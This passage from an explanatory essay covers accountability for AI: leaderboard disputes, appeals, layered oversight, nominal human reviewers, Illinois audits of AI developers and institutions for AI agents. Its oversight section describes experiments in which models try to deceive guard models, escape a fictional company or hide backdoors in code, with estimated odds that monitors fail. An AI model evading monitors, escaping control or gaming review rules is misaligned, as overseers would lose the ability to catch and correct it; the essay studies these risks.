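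A company that chooses among versions of a model that really differ may find a better one, or one that merely suits the site's voters. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that models can become too closely fitted to the formats and subjects popular there. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, training on more of the site's data raised a model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on a test of similar questions but helped little on other tasks.

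Several of these researchers work for Cohere, which competes in the ranking, and the site's organisers dispute some of their claims. The site, now called Arena, says that open models made up 40.9% of its ranking, not 8.8%. The two sides seem to disagree mostly about what counts as open. Singh and colleagues estimated that 8.9% of the data went to fully open-source models and 29.7% to models that people can download but whose development is less open, a total of 38.6%. Arena also denies that private testing can add 100 points to a score.

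LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy*, updated in September 2025, limits the ranking to generally available models. This should prevent a repeat of the Llama 4 case, but a company could still test many versions and release the luckiest.

### Appeals without a higher court

An appeal depends on the loser noticing the mistake. A failed asylum applicant at least knows he has lost. Someone who follows slightly bad advice from a model may never learn that it was bad, and a company may never discover a hidden flaw in its new software. A developer could pay people to contest a random sample of the model's work, but that would be closer to an audit than an appeal.

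Appeal courts also settle what rules mean. Some developers train their models to follow a written set of principles, often called a constitution. *Alignment is social* (Hadfield, 2025) argues that a constitution makes little sense without institutions to resolve disputes about vague terms such as "due process". If the developer writes the principles and settles every dispute about them, users have nobody independent to appeal to.

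The higher body must also be able to recognise the error, which is difficult if the AI system is more capable than any available judge. One proposed solution is to build oversight in layers. A weak but trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, and if the stronger model passes, it becomes the trusted judge of the next.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how well this might work. They had guard models play against opponents that tried to defeat their oversight, and rated both on the scale that chess players use. If the guard's rating is $E_G$ and the opponent's is $E_H$, then

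$$P(\text{guard wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}.$$

A guard with the same rating as its opponent wins half the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins about 9% of the time.

Splitting oversight into more steps helps only if guarding is easier than deceiving. Suppose the most capable model is 400 points stronger than the first guard in general ability, and each point of general ability adds a point to a player's rating in the game. If guarding is easier than deceiving by another 400 points, a single step succeeds 50% of the time. Two steps of 200 points each succeed 76% of the time, so both succeed 58% of the time. If guarding is no easier than deceiving, a single step succeeds 9% of the time, while two smaller steps each succeed 24% of the time, so both succeed only 6% of the time.

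Engels and colleagues calculated the best number of layers for each of four games. The table gives their estimates for a 400-point gap in general ability.

| Game | The guard's task | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw that the opponent has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Mafia | Work out, with other villagers, which player is secretly the killer | 13.5% |
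| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |

Debate looks much better than the others, but a judge who guessed would be right half the time. The estimates get worse as the gap widens.

These figures aren't forecasts of real disasters. Engels and colleagues measured single steps and calculated the combined result of several, rather than running a full sequence. They also told the models to deceive, and in Wargames another model decided whether the AI had escaped. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that a long chain of weak judges can replace a competent judge.

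### Human reviewers with no real power

A company can reassure the public by having a person approve what its AI system does. Kasneci and Kasneci call this "fictional human oversight" if the reviewer lacks the time, evidence, expertise or authority to judge independently. The approval may then do harm, because other people become less careful when they see it.

A reviewer who approves 99% of decisions may be supervising an excellent system or may have stopped reading, and the approval rate can't distinguish the two. Kasneci and Kasneci suggest recording how long each review takes, how often reviewers overrule the system and how many planted errors they catch. Their paper offers no new data, but quality reviewers at the US Board of Veterans' Appeals similarly lacked power, since the judges could ignore them.

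Rosenbacke and colleagues want a named person to answer for every consequential decision, including the standing instructions that agents carry out. Someone must have the power to stop the system and something to lose if they fail to use it. The company would have to disclose whether anyone had ever used or tested that power, and publish how long it takes to build a system and how long it takes to check it.

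A named person can easily become a scapegoat, or refuse every risk to protect himself. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare someone who refuses every risk to a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by turning away the sickest patients. They would therefore judge the decision by whether the person disclosed the evidence and answered warnings, even if the result was bad. This is fair to the person, but someone competent must again decide whether the answers were good enough.

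### Who audits the developers?

Holding companies responsible for their models requires someone to check the companies. In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require yearly independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028. The law goes further than similar ones in California and New York. According to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, it probably covers only a handful of companies, those with over \$500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than $10^{26}$ computing operations.

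The developer hires the auditor and presumably pays it. This is a serious weakness, because auditors in the Gujarat experiment became far more honest when factories no longer chose or paid them. The auditor also mainly checks whether the developer has complied with a safety framework that the developer wrote, so a developer could pass the audit by following inadequate rules.

The state's attorney general and its emergency management agency receive the reports, so they are best placed to notice a lenient auditor. The National Law Review says they get the full reports, while Hunton's wording suggests the reports may be redacted. Redactions would make it much harder for them to check the auditor's work. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports that only the attorney general can seek penalties, of up to \$3 million per violation. For the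 smallest company covered, one such penalty is at most 0.6% of annual revenue.

It isn't clear who is qualified to do the audits. Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, says the law describes a profession that does not exist. Daniel Didech, who sponsored the bill in the state's House, told colleagues that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the work. TechNet, an industry group, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. That is a good objection when auditors must judge whether a company's safeguards are adequate, but a much weaker one when they check facts, such as whether the company ran the tests it had promised or reported a serious incident within the required 72 hours.

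Cost is a less convincing objection. Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026) quotes the head of a startup coalition, who called audits an "expensive requirement" for firms with few or no lawyers. But firms that small are unlikely to reach the revenue threshold. Because the bill would cover so few companies, Illinois could also charge them all a fee, assign auditors at random and pay a second team to repeat part of each audit.

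Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, committed his company in September 2026 to giving outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same commitment. Such evaluators could see much more than a yearly auditor. But the arrangement is voluntary, so the company can presumably choose the evaluators and end their access. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that evaluators should not be paid by the company or answer to it, and note that at most laboratories an outsider can warn or publish but cannot stop anything. Someone would also have to check the evaluators, who may grow sympathetic to the people they work with every day.

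### Institutions designed for AI agents

Törnberg proposes designing new institutions for groups of AI agents instead of giving agents roles in human ones. He sets out seven principles and applies them to scientific research done by agents.

| Principle | Problem | Example in science |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal contributions | Agents use shared resources without helping to maintain them | Operators earn the right to submit papers by reviewing others |
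| Accountable authority | Evaluators may be biased or favour one operator | Editors must perform well to keep their role, and authors can appeal |
| Separate functions | Different decisions need different standards | Reviewers judge whether a paper is sound, and a separate process judges its importance |
| Independent views | Agents may share the same errors | Reviewers from different operators give verdicts before seeing each other's |
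| Criticism and correction | Agents quickly build on one another's mistakes | Agents earn rewards for replications and well-founded challenges |
| Human direction | A capable group may pursue goals that people did not choose | People set the research goals and agents choose the methods |
| Learning and adaptation | Participants find ways around the rules | Organisers test the rules by experiment and revise them |

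Some of these methods may work less well for AI than for people. Reviewing a paper takes a scientist hours, so requiring reviews in exchange for submissions discourages careless papers. An AI review can cost less than a dollar, so an operator could earn the right to submit hundreds of papers by producing hundreds of superficial reviews. Törnberg recognises this danger and suggests reviewing the reviews. Independence is also hard to achieve, because even models from different companies make many of the same mistakes.

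Törnberg himself warns that principles from human institutions may not transfer, because nobody knows how groups of agents will respond to them. He proposes giving groups of agents the same models, tasks and resources, and changing only the rules. For example, one group might have to review papers to publish, while reviewing would be voluntary in the other. Researchers would measure how well each group solved problems and, separately, whether it stayed within the limits people set.

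A developer can run the same agents many times under each rule, a comparison that human institutions can rarely make. The British Academy's lottery, for example, had to be compared with fellowships that served different researchers. Results from the agents might not hold for the next generation of models, so someone would have to keep repeating the experiments. Törnberg also runs MoltJournal, a journal for AI agents that uses several of his principles, but his paper reports no results from it.

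Törnberg suggests measuring how well the agents do research by using problems with solutions that people can verify, papers with known errors and studies that outsiders can repeat. A rule that works well on these tests might still fail when agents have to judge which questions are worth asking.
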